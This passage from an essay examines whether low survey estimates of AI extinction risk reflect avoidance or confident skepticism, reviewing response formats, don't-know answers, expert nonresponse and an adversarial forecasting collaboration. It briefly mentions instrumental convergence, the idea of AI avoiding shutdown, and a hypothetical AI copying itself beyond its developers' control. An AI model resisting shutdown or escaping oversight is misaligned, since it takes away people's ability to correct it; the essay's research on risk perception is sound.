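DeMarree and colleagues also describe experiments in which making people feel happy or powerful affected how certain they were of whatever they were thinking about. Other research they review found that people become more certain when they believe they have thought hard about a subject or have complete information. Someone who has repeated one reassuring objection to themselves a dozen times may sincerely believe they have thought hard about AI, and become more certain as a result.

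A researcher could allow for the general tendency by asking respondents how certain they are about several unrelated matters and checking whether they are unusually certain about AI. The unrelated questions should come before any mention of AI. If McGregor and colleagues are right, a frightening question about extinction could also make respondents more certain about unrelated matters, and the comparison would then cancel out the effect the researcher was looking for.

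A researcher could use the same effect to test whether a question about extinction threatens people. A random half of the sample would answer the extinction question before one about capital punishment, and the other half would answer them in the opposite order. If the first group held its views on capital punishment more firmly, that would be some evidence of threat. The test would not identify which respondents felt threatened, and it would need far more than 17 people in each group.

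### How the answer format can produce a low number

People can give a very low estimate simply because of how they are asked for it in a survey. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the public with the participants in its 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

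In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked for odds instead. It first showed respondents ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

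It is hard to believe that the graduates had become hundreds of thousands of times more avoidant between the two surveys. Many of them probably thought extinction was unlikely but had no settled number in mind, so they looked for an answer that seemed suitably small, which was 2% on a percentage scale and one in many millions after a list that included lightning and the presidency.

The follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed out that people usually see odds used for very rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events that could easily happen, such as a party winning an election. Another suspected that the examples mattered more and proposed showing people the same examples as percentages,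 which would be easy to do and would separate the two explanations.

Research on how people read numbers gives some support to the first explanation. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk as smaller when it is shown as a percentage, such as 5%, than as a frequency, such as 1 in 20. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", a person who wants to express the same mild concern as "1 in X" will choose a larger X. This effect seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference unless the examples also influenced the answers.

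Specialists may be less sensitive to the format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect in the public survey but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. If that is right, consistency between formats could indicate confidence. A confident respondent who says 0.1% should also say something near 1 in 1,000, while an uninformed one might say 2% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. Avoidant respondents are harder to predict, since someone determined to call the risk negligible could do so consistently in any format.

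Scales that allow only whole percentages create a different problem. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. On a slider with one-point steps, that forecaster must choose between 0% and 1%. Taken literally, an answer of 0% means that no evidence could change the person's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Most people who choose zero presumably mean only that the chance is too small to bother with.

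Some experienced forecasters answer exactly zero even when they are free to use decimals. Seven of the 163 tournament participants who forecast human extinction from AI did so, as did ten of the 161 who forecast extinction from nuclear war. This suggests that the habit has little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Researchers should therefore ask about several dangers in the same format before interpreting a low answer about one of them.

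Thinking about a tiny probability can also change a person's estimate of it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the institute about plans to follow up the tournament, describes two opposite errors. People usually treat very small probabilities as if they were zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If respondents' estimates rise after a researcher persuades them to dwell on extinction, the researcher may conclude that their avoidance has broken down, but calm people's estimates might rise in the same way. The researcher could check by asking another group to dwell on an unlikely event that frightens nobody.

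A better scale would offer odds in large steps, from "1 in 2" through "1 in 1,000" and "1 in a million" to "less than 1 in a billion", with a separate option for "impossible". Printing the matching percentage beside each option would help people who find one format easier than the other. The scale would still influence the answers, because people tend to treat the middle of a list as normal, and many of the listed probabilities would be very small. Randomly assigning each half of the sample a different scale would at least show how large that influence was.

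### AI surveys that ask about confidence

At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares also asked attendees how confident they were in their estimates of AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.72 before the event to 3.02 after it, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence increased most, by 0.8 points, among people who had previously heard only a little about the topic. The talk, discussion and questions took about an hour, so people can evidently become more confident in their estimates without much study.

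People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that the arguments had clarified the issue for them. That is plausible for newcomers, but a persuasive speaker can also leave an audience surer than the arguments justify. These figures describe the audience as a whole, so they do not show how confident the few people with low estimates were.

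Two details of the wording would matter in a survey meant to detect avoidance. The lowest probability answer was "under 5%", so someone who couldn't decide between 0.01% and 4% could still be completely confident in it. The highest confidence rating was labeled a "firm, unchangeable view". A careful skeptic who was almost certain of a low estimate but open to new evidence would have to choose a lower rating, while someone who refused to think about the question any further could choose the highest.

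*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey on a different question, whether AI systems will ever be able to feel and perceive. The May 2024 survey, which included questions about confidence, covered 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed and a 70% chance that one would exist by 2100. The public's medians were 5% and 60%.

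The researchers and the public were both "somewhat confident" in their forecasts, with median ratings of 51 and 52 on a scale from 0 to 100. If stated confidence reflected knowledge of AI, the researchers should have scored higher, though knowing how to build AI systems may not help much in judging whether they feel anything. Some respondents may also have chosen a number near 50 to mean that they didn't know. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28 points, but the averages don't show whether people who gave low probabilities were surer than the rest. The averages also combine confidence in forecasts for 2024 and 2100, and someone could be sure about 2024 but unsure about 2100.

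The survey by Dreksler and colleagues also shows that "confident" can mean two different things. In the question about forecasts, respondents used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted their own answers. A separate question used the same scale to ask how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. There, the number expressed how probable it would have to seem to them that the system could feel. A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely might similarly answer "not at all confident" to a question about AI risk, meaning that they are not at all confident it will happen. A researcher who took this as doubt about the estimate would mistake a firm skeptic for someone unsure. Repeating the person's own number in the question would be safer: "You said 0.1%. How likely is it that you would say more than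 1% after a week of studying the arguments?"

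## Don't-know answers, refusals and dropping out

Some people choose "don't know", skip the question, close the survey or ignore the invitation. Researchers often treat them as missing data, but some may be avoiding the subject, as others do by giving a low number. If a survey doesn't offer "don't know", someone who would have chosen it has to give a number, and in a survey about AI, researchers could then count that person as a skeptic.

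### Four reasons to say "don't know"

Respondents may answer "don't know" because they know too little to form an estimate. Those in a hurry may choose it because it takes no thought, which survey researchers call satisficing. Others may have thought about the question and decided that nobody can predict the answer, and avoidant respondents may not want to think about it.

Orom, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *Low Health Literacy and Health Information Avoidance but Not Satisficing Help Explain "Don't Know" Responses*, examined all four explanations in a nationally representative sample of 1,005 people. They asked participants about their risk of diabetes and colon cancer, in absolute terms and compared with other people. They also measured participants' health literacy, knowledge of risk factors, tendency to avoid health information and belief that illness is unpredictable. To detect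 satisficing, they looked for people who ignored instructions, gave the same answer to everything, answered haphazardly or finished suspiciously fast.

Respondents who avoided health information were more likely than others to say "don't know", but careless respondents were not. Each extra unit on the avoidance measure multiplied the odds of a don't-know answer by 1.21 to 1.28, depending on the question. Avoidance also had a smaller, indirect effect (odds ratios of 1.05 to 1.15), because avoidant respondents knew less about risk factors, and people who knew less said "don't know" more often. Believing that illness is unpredictable made a tiny difference, and only for diabetes.

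The indirect effect makes it harder to separate avoidant people from uninformed ones. Someone who has switched off every program about AI for two years will know little about it, and a researcher using a knowledge quiz would wrongly conclude that they had never taken an interest. The relationship could also run the other way, since Orom and colleagues measured everything at one time. People may start to avoid health information because they find it confusing.

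### Classifying one person

With an odds ratio of 1.28 per unit of avoidance, a researcher can infer very little about how avoidant an individual is from a "don't know" answer. Suppose 15% of people with ordinary levels of avoidance say "don't know". Their odds of saying it are 15 to 85, and multiplying those odds by 1.28 gives about 19 to 85, or 18%, for people who are one unit more avoidant. The likelihood ratio is 18% divided by 15%, or about 1.2.

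If a researcher initially believed that a fifth of the sample was avoidant in this sense, a don't-know answer should raise the probability that the person who gave it is avoidant from 20% to about 23%. Even if the avoidant fifth scored three units higher than everyone else, 27% of them would say "don't know", and the answer would raise the probability to only 31%, so more than two-thirds of the people who gave it would still not be avoidant.

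### Evidence against avoidance as the main cause

Instead of avoiding information about a threat, people can take it in and then dispute it or decide that it applies to others. Janssen and Waters (2016), in *Don't Know Responding to Risk Perception Measures in Relation to Defensive Processes*, looked for a link between this kind of defensiveness and don't-know answers. They analyzed data from 835 people who had answered eight questions about their risk of colon cancer and of other diseases related to physical activity, such as diabetes and stroke. Scores on the overall defensiveness scale did not significantly predict don't-know answers to any of the eight questions.

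When Janssen and Waters divided the scale into four parts, they found five significant associations. Two involved exempting oneself from the risk and three involved arguing against the information. However, testing four parts against eight questions gives 32 tests, and one or two of those should reach significance by chance. All five p-values were 0.03 or 0.04, so none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Janssen and Waters considered the evidence inconclusive.

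Another probable reason for don't-know answers in the same data is that many people had some feeling about the risk but couldn't turn it into a likelihood. Half the questions were about how likely people thought they were to get a disease, and the other half were about how they felt about the risk. In *Understanding Differences Between Cognitive and Affective Risk Perceptions* (Janssen and Waters, 2016), 24.3% said "don't know" when judging their own risk of colon cancer, but only 15.0% did when asked about their feelings. The gaps on the other questions were smaller. If dread were the main obstacle, the question about feelings should have been at least as hard to answer. People who can't put a percentage on extinction may likewise be able to say how worried they are.

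Hay, Schofield and colleagues (2021), in *Examining strategies for addressing high levels of 'I don't know' responding*, ran an experiment that could have supported either ignorance or avoidance as the explanation for don't-know answers. They recruited 1,276 people who had already said that they didn't know their risk of diabetes or colorectal cancer. Participants read either a standard or a simplified text about the disease, and some also did a self-affirmation exercise. The simplified text should have helped people who hadn't understood the subject, and the exercise should have helped people who were avoiding it, but neither reduced don't-know answers.

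This is some evidence against the idea that dread keeps people from answering, but the exercise may have failed to lower anyone's defenses. In the same experiment, the best predictors of whether a participant switched from "don't know" to an estimate were information avoidance, health literacy and the belief that the disease is unpredictable. Knowledge of risk factors did not predict switching, so ignorance of the facts can't be the whole explanation either. A person can know that weight and family history affect diabetes without being able to estimate their own risk. Someone who can recite the arguments about AI may have the same trouble estimating a probability.

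Avoidant people may also give a low number instead of saying "don't know". *Double burden of COVID-19 knowledge deficit* reports that people who thought they were less likely to catch COVID-19, and people who worried less about it, were more likely to avoid information about it. Some may have been protecting a comfortable belief, while others may have had good reason to feel safe and so little reason to read more. If some avoidant people give low numbers and others say "don't know", neither response will identify all of them.

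### When surveys leave the option out

Kiviniemi, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *'Don't know' responding and estimates of perceived risk*, tested what happens when a survey has no don't-know option. They asked 960 people about their risk of four health problems and offered the option to a randomly chosen group, who used it for between 3.5% and 12.7% of answers. More than a quarter of the sample used it at least once, but only 2.7% used it for more than half of the questions. Lazy respondents would have used it more often. Kiviniemi and colleagues concluded that most people who chose it didn't know enough to estimate their risk.

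On every question about absolute risk, the average estimate was also higher when people could say "don't know", probably because those who would have chosen that option gave unusually low numbers when they couldn't. For example, if nine people give an average estimate of 30%, and including a tenth who would have said "don't know" lowers the average to 29%, the tenth person must have answered 20%.

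In *We Don't Know What They "Don't Know"* (2020), Waters, Hay and colleagues call the estimates from surveys without a don't-know option "spuriously low". They also warn against excluding people who answer "don't know", because these people tend to have less education, less health knowledge and more difficulty with numbers than other respondents. In their research, the share of don't-know answers ranged from 1.6% to 69.3%, depending on the population, the disease and whether the survey offered the option.

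If this result carries over to AI, a survey that requires a number will produce some low estimates of extinction risk from people who had no view before reading the question. *Dismissing "Don't Know" Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items Threatens the Validity* makes the general point that people have to form a perception of risk, and may not have done so when a researcher asks.

Researchers can also offer "don't know" and then gently challenge it. Denman, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing "I Don't Know" Responses and Missing Survey Data*, studied an interview survey in which some interviewers encouraged people to use the response scale after an initial "don't know". Of 164 people who did not get this prompt, 55.7% gave don't-know answers, compared with 19.6% of the 102 who did. The extra answers were informative, because people's sense of their own susceptibility was more closely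 related to their intentions when interviewers used the prompt than when researchers discarded the don't-know answers or replaced them with an average.

Many people who say "don't know" can therefore give a meaningful answer if asked again. However, the interviewers did not ask why people had hesitated, and the study was not originally designed to test the prompt. In an AI survey, the follow-up could be "What would be your best guess?" An uninformed person has no particular reason to refuse. An avoidant person might refuse twice or choose the lowest number available, but someone who thinks the probability is unknowable might also refuse twice.

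### "Fifty-fifty" and other disguised don't-knows

Some people who don't know the answer still give a number. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed a strange cluster of answers at 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They traced it to open-ended questions, where some people wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in "I have no idea". The cluster disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit response options.

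Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then whether that number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. The numbers given by people who said they did not know were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they were poorer measures of risk.

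This habit could badly distort comparisons between people who know equally little about AI. If two people have no estimate, but one writes 50% and the other writes 1%, the first seems terrified and the second seems to be a skeptic or in denial.

People may also answer 0% because it is convenient. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared open-ended questions with a visual scale from 0% to 100% in a Dutch survey about death, flu and other health matters. The visual scale reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Some people who write "0%" for extinction from AI might therefore choose a different number on a visual scale.

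An AI survey could easily add the question that Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked in 2012, "Is that a good estimate, or do you not know the chances?" It should separate many uninformed people who give low estimates from those who are confident in them. It would be less useful for identifying avoidant people, because they might give either answer.

### Don't-know answers in polls about AI

In the September 2026 poll by Public First, 37% of US adults either rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity below "moderate" or gave no opinion. According to a Chinese-language report from the Russian news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, which leaves about 15% who gave no opinion. People who gave no opinion outnumbered those who saw no risk by about two to one. If the poll had required an answer and half of the people without an opinion had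 chosen "no risk", the "no risk" group would have roughly doubled without anyone changing their mind.

YouGov asked more broadly whether people were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Among all Americans, 41% were concerned and 45% were not, leaving about 14% who gave neither answer. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, leaving about 6%. Familiarity with technology could plausibly explain the difference. People in the industry also have more reason than most to find the idea painful, because it concerns their own work, yet fewer of them gave neither answer.

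These rates are unremarkable compared with those for disease, where between 10.5% and 24.3% of participants said "don't know" to each question that Janssen and Waters studied. The comparison is rough because the polls used different wording and response options, but it gives no sign that the thought of extinction makes unusually many people say "don't know".

Published figures often don't separate people who have no opinion from people who wouldn't discuss the subject. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, reports "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in one column. A more useful survey would offer separate answers such as "I don't know enough to say", "Nobody can know this" and "I'd rather not think about it". Few avoidant people might choose the last answer, since it requires admitting to the avoidance, but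 a calm skeptic would have little reason to choose it.

"Nobody can know this" needs its own category because health research may understate how often people mean this by "don't know". Doctors can estimate a patient's risk of diabetes from statistics, so a patient who doesn't know that risk lacks information that others could supply. No such statistics exist for extinction from AI, and a person could study the arguments for months and reasonably conclude that no number is justified. The belief that the outcome is unpredictable barely mattered in the study by Orom and colleagues, but it could be a common reason for don't-know answers about AI, including among well-informed people.

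### Experts who decline to answer

Surveys of AI experts lose far more people to refusals and unanswered invitations than to don't-know answers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited 549 experts in 2012 and 2013 to say when machines would be able to do most human jobs and what the consequences would be, but only 170 replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since at least the early 1970s, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. The invitation had asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise was futile.

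Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 survey by the research organization AI Impacts after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. For some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was also invited but did not take part. She said she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

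All three would appear in the data only as non-respondents. Dreyfus was expressing a considered opinion, and he probably had something close to a confident low expectation. Dietterich's objection doesn't imply a low estimate, because he wanted a careful analysis of the risks and policies to reduce them. Mitchell's explanation gives no indication of her estimate. None of them mentioned finding the subject upsetting, but someone who found it upsetting might also prefer to cite method or lack of time.

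People with the same objections to a survey can also differ in whether they answer it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. If he had reached that view before taking the survey, his answers might have been missing too.

Refusals like Dreyfus's could make a group of experts look more worried than it is. The results from Müller and Bostrom's four groups are consistent with this. The last column gives the average probability that advanced AI, if built, will be "extremely bad", which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

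| Group | Response rate | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 6% |

The groups with higher response rates also gave higher estimates, which is what we would expect if unworried people tended to ignore the questionnaire. But people in the top two rows had also attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organize or host, so they knew who was asking, and an interest in the subject may have drawn them to those conferences. Four groups are too few to tell these explanations apart.

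To find out what the missing experts thought, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to take part. Three did. Two expected advanced AI earlier than their group's average and median, while the third expected it earlier than the average but mostly later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected it later, but three people are too few to settle this, and the most determined refusers still hadn't answered. The comparison also covered only when people expected advanced AI, not how dangerous they thought it would be.

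### How far missing answers could move a median

AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides better figures on dropout. According to its methods *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when AI could replace AI researchers, had a 90% response rate.

These figures limit how much dropouts and skipped questions could have distorted the median estimate of extinction risk. Suppose 100 people start the survey and the five least worried drop out. The true median is around the 50th person from the bottom, who is now 45th of the remaining 95, or at roughly the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. If the least worried 5% of those remaining also skip the question, the true median is around the 45th percentile. AI Impacts checked the answers at these percentiles for its two sets of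 questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and both were still 5%, the same as the reported median for most versions of the questions.

People who never started the survey are a bigger problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. If all the others had put the risk below 1%, the true median would be below 1% too. That is very unlikely, since many will have ignored the email for reasons like Mitchell's, but the survey data can't rule it out.

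AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or about 1,700 people, stayed away because of their opinions. Suppose that all of them would have given lower estimates than anyone else, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. For the question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, that percentile is still 5%. Refusals on this scale would therefore leave the median unchanged, though they could noticeably increase the share of researchers with estimates below 1%.

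The 10% figure is the weak point. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they were not taking part, and only 12 people used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI or too much attention to long-term risks. If opinion-based refusals were several times more common than 10%, the true median could be lower. Avoidant researchers would be especially hard to count this way, because someone who doesn't want to think about the subject is unlikely to follow a link and explain why.

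Still, few researchers seem to have quit the survey when they reached the questions about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that those questions were coming. About 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for everyone else. So even people without firm views mostly gave a number, and it was usually not close to zero.

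Avoidance can be common even when few people drop out. AI Impacts paid respondents, which gave them a reason to finish, and anyone who found the extinction question unpleasant could type "0" and move on. A researcher could test whether the subject drives people away by asking half the sample about extinction and the other half an equally difficult question about something harmless, such as the chance of a permanent settlement on Mars by 2100. More dropouts on the extinction question would suggest that something about it puts people off, although some people might leave just because they think the question is silly.

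## Reasons given and response to counterarguments

Researchers can ask respondents to explain their estimates. Confident respondents should be able to say why they think a catastrophe is unlikely and what would change their minds. Avoidant respondents should find this harder, because explaining an estimate requires thinking about the danger. But explanations also vary with knowledge, verbal skill and patience with surveys, and a researcher could mistake a lack of any of these for avoidance.

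### Scoring an explanation

Suppose a survey asks everyone who puts the risk below 1% why they think so, what would raise their estimate, and what the best argument on the other side is. Coders who can't see anyone's other answers could give one point for each of these:

- a mechanism, such as a step on the way to catastrophe that would probably fail
- a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which the person is generalizing
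- an observation that would raise the estimate
- a statement of the opposing case that its supporters would accept

In two invented answers, Carl and Dina both put the risk at 0.5%. Carl writes, "They said the same about the millennium bug. The companies like the hype and the doomers like the attention. Nothing would change my mind, because it won't happen." Dina writes, "An AI would need a reason to kill everyone, the means to do it, and enough time before anyone noticed. Smaller disasters would come first, and governments would react, as they did with air travel. I'd go up to 5% if an AI copied itself onto outside computers and its developers couldn't shut it down. The other side would say that a clever AI would behave well until it was too strong to stop."

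Dina scores four points. Carl scores one for citing the millennium bug, which is a reference class, though a thin one. He describes the motives of worried people instead of their argument, and rules out changing his mind.

Carl sounds like the people PauseAI describes, but he may just have filled in the survey without much thought. Well-informed skeptics sometimes write this way too. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, quotes a skeptic who cited the millennium bug and complained that the worried group spent too much time in "silos". That skeptic had just taken part in an eight-week exchange with the worried group.

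Uninformed people will also score low. Suppose 70% of avoidant people, 80% of uninformed people and 20% of confident people score no more than one point. If the other people who give low estimates are half uninformed and half confident, 50% of them score that low, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. Among people who already know the main arguments, the ratio would be 3.5, because the comparison group would include only confident people. The scoring would work best after a question about what people have read or heard, although that question would screen out anyone who has avoided the arguments altogether.

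Real answers are often harder to score than Carl's and Dina's. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts to read a short article and say what they found most implausible or problematic about it. One scornfully objected to extending trends from a graph, pointing out that if computer chips kept improving at their past rate, transistors would eventually have to be smaller than physics allows. Despite its tone, that answer gives a mechanism. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," which could be a dismissal or a fair assessment. A third complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI, which looks like a change of subject. Coders should score content separately from tone, since people can be rude about an argument they have understood.

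### Listening for defensiveness

The points scheme records what an explanation contains. In *Defensive Verbal Behavior Assessment*, Feldman Barrett, Williams and Fong (2002) developed a way to code how people talk about something threatening. They interviewed 51 undergraduates, asking five neutral questions and then 20 meant to threaten the students' view of themselves. One asked them to describe a time they had broken their own moral code. Two coders listened to each recording and rated every answer from 0 to 3. The examples about AI in the table are invented.

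| Score | How the person handles the threat | What this might sound like about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acknowledges it and the feelings it brings, or is plainly not threatened | "It would be awful for my children, but I don't expect it." |
| 1 | Acknowledges it but plays it down | "It's possible, I suppose, but everything has risks." |
| 2 | Mostly denies or avoids it, and speaks impersonally | "People always adapt. Nobody sensible worries about that." |
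| 3 | Shows little or no awareness of it, and distorts the subject heavily | "AI will be wonderful. The only danger is the people scaring everyone." |

The coders agreed fairly well about the threatening questions (reliability of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) but less well about the neutral ones (0.41). In a second study with 65 students, Feldman Barrett and colleagues chose more uncomfortable questions and trained the coders to a fixed standard, and reliability on the threatening questions rose to 0.84.

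Some evidence also suggested that the scores measured defensiveness. Students who spoke more defensively scored higher on a self-deception questionnaire (a correlation of 0.40) and tended to say afterward that the interview had been less threatening (−0.46). Vocabulary was not significantly related to the scores, so the coders were probably not mistaking inarticulate students for defensive ones. However, the correlation with threat could also have arisen because students who openly described their worst behavior felt more threatened by what they had just told a stranger.

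In the second study, interviewers asked half the students only neutral follow-up questions. With the other half, they repeated back the main idea and feeling in each answer and pointed out contradictions. Students who scored high on self-deception became much more defensive when interviewers did this, while the other three groups all looked similar. A polite written survey could therefore miss the difference between avoidance of AI risk and confident low expectations, and an interviewer who wanted to detect avoidance might have to say something like, "You told me it's impossible, but you also said you turn the news off when it comes up."

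Interviewers who press people can create some of the defensiveness they are looking for. Feldman Barrett and colleagues point out that a defensive answer may reflect the situation rather than a lasting trait. Average scores were low, at 0.89 for students high in self-deception and 0.63 for those low in it. The researchers had picked these students from the top and bottom thirds of a larger group, so differences among ordinary respondents would probably be smaller.

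The coding also needs changes for use on forecasts. Forecasters should answer impersonally about the chance of extinction, so coders shouldn't treat that as evasive, as they would if someone answered impersonally about their own moral failings. A more personal question would work better, such as "How would you feel if you came to believe the risk was 20%?", because a confident skeptic can answer "terrified" without changing their estimate.

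### Eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration exposed low estimators to counterarguments for two months, whereas an interview lasts about an hour. The institute chose eleven skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in its 2022 tournament. It also chose eleven people it called "concerned", because it expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

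The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from organizations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most also debated on an online forum. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

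Few of the estimates moved far, as the figures from Rosenberg and colleagues show.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth estimate rose only because the initial figure had been mistyped. The median went up slightly and the mean went down, so the group did not move clearly in either direction. The team published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*.

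After 80 hours, the skeptics' median odds had risen by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's had fallen by a factor of 1.33, so the two groups moved by similar relative amounts. The skeptics' change may look like stubbornness, largely because it is only 0.02 when expressed in percentage points. Some of the concerned group's movement also had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six people in that group who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

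Small changes in belief are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when scholars who had taken part in such projects were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Those scholars often had their own theories to protect. The skeptics in the AI project, most of them superforecasters, had less at stake, and one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that they could have raised their estimates to 2% or 3% without losing much. The same commenter thought that people in AI safety had a stronger motive for bias, because being right would make their work enormously important.

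The skeptics also understood what they were rejecting. At the end, the institute asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the skeptics' list of arguments for worry was much the same as the concerned group's own. It included the speed of recent progress, the technical difficulty of making AI do what people intend, commercial pressure to cut corners, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding being shut down.

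The skeptics' list omitted the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. Another commenter on the institute's summary thought this omission revealed the real disagreement, because the skeptics' own leading argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. That may be so, but the only quote Rosenberg and colleagues give of the omitted argument is three words from one concerned participant.

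### Were the skeptics avoiding anything?

The skeptics' other forecasts are stronger evidence against avoidance than their summaries are. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. They also gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population, or a collapse in human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

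Someone avoiding a frightening thought might still give these answers, because a danger centuries away is easier to live with. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, four centuries later than the concerned group did. The institute lists the long gap between powerful AI and AI dominance as something it wants to understand better. But some skeptics gave reasons for the gap, such as the need for physical as well as mental abilities and a "long tail" of tasks that would still require people.

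Postponement also doesn't explain why the median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe. People who couldn't bear to think about mass death would have no reason to accept billions of deaths more readily than extinction. The difference makes sense if the skeptics meant what they said about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Many of them also found their own numbers alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

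Avoidance is therefore a poor explanation for most of these estimates, though it could still have influenced one or two of the eleven people. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that motivated thinking on both sides may be one reason so much discussion produced so little agreement.

The study provides very little evidence about avoidance among other people with low estimates, because of how the institute chose the skeptics. It wanted people who had written good explanations, worked well with others, and were willing to spend weeks on the subject. Each requirement would tend to exclude avoidant people. Suppose that 30% of all low estimators are avoidant, and an avoidant person is one-tenth as likely as anyone else to pass the selection. Only about 4% of those who pass will be avoidant, so a group of eleven would contain, on average, fewer than one. We would therefore expect the skeptics to behave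 as they did whether avoidance is common or very rare in the general population.

### Conditions named in advance

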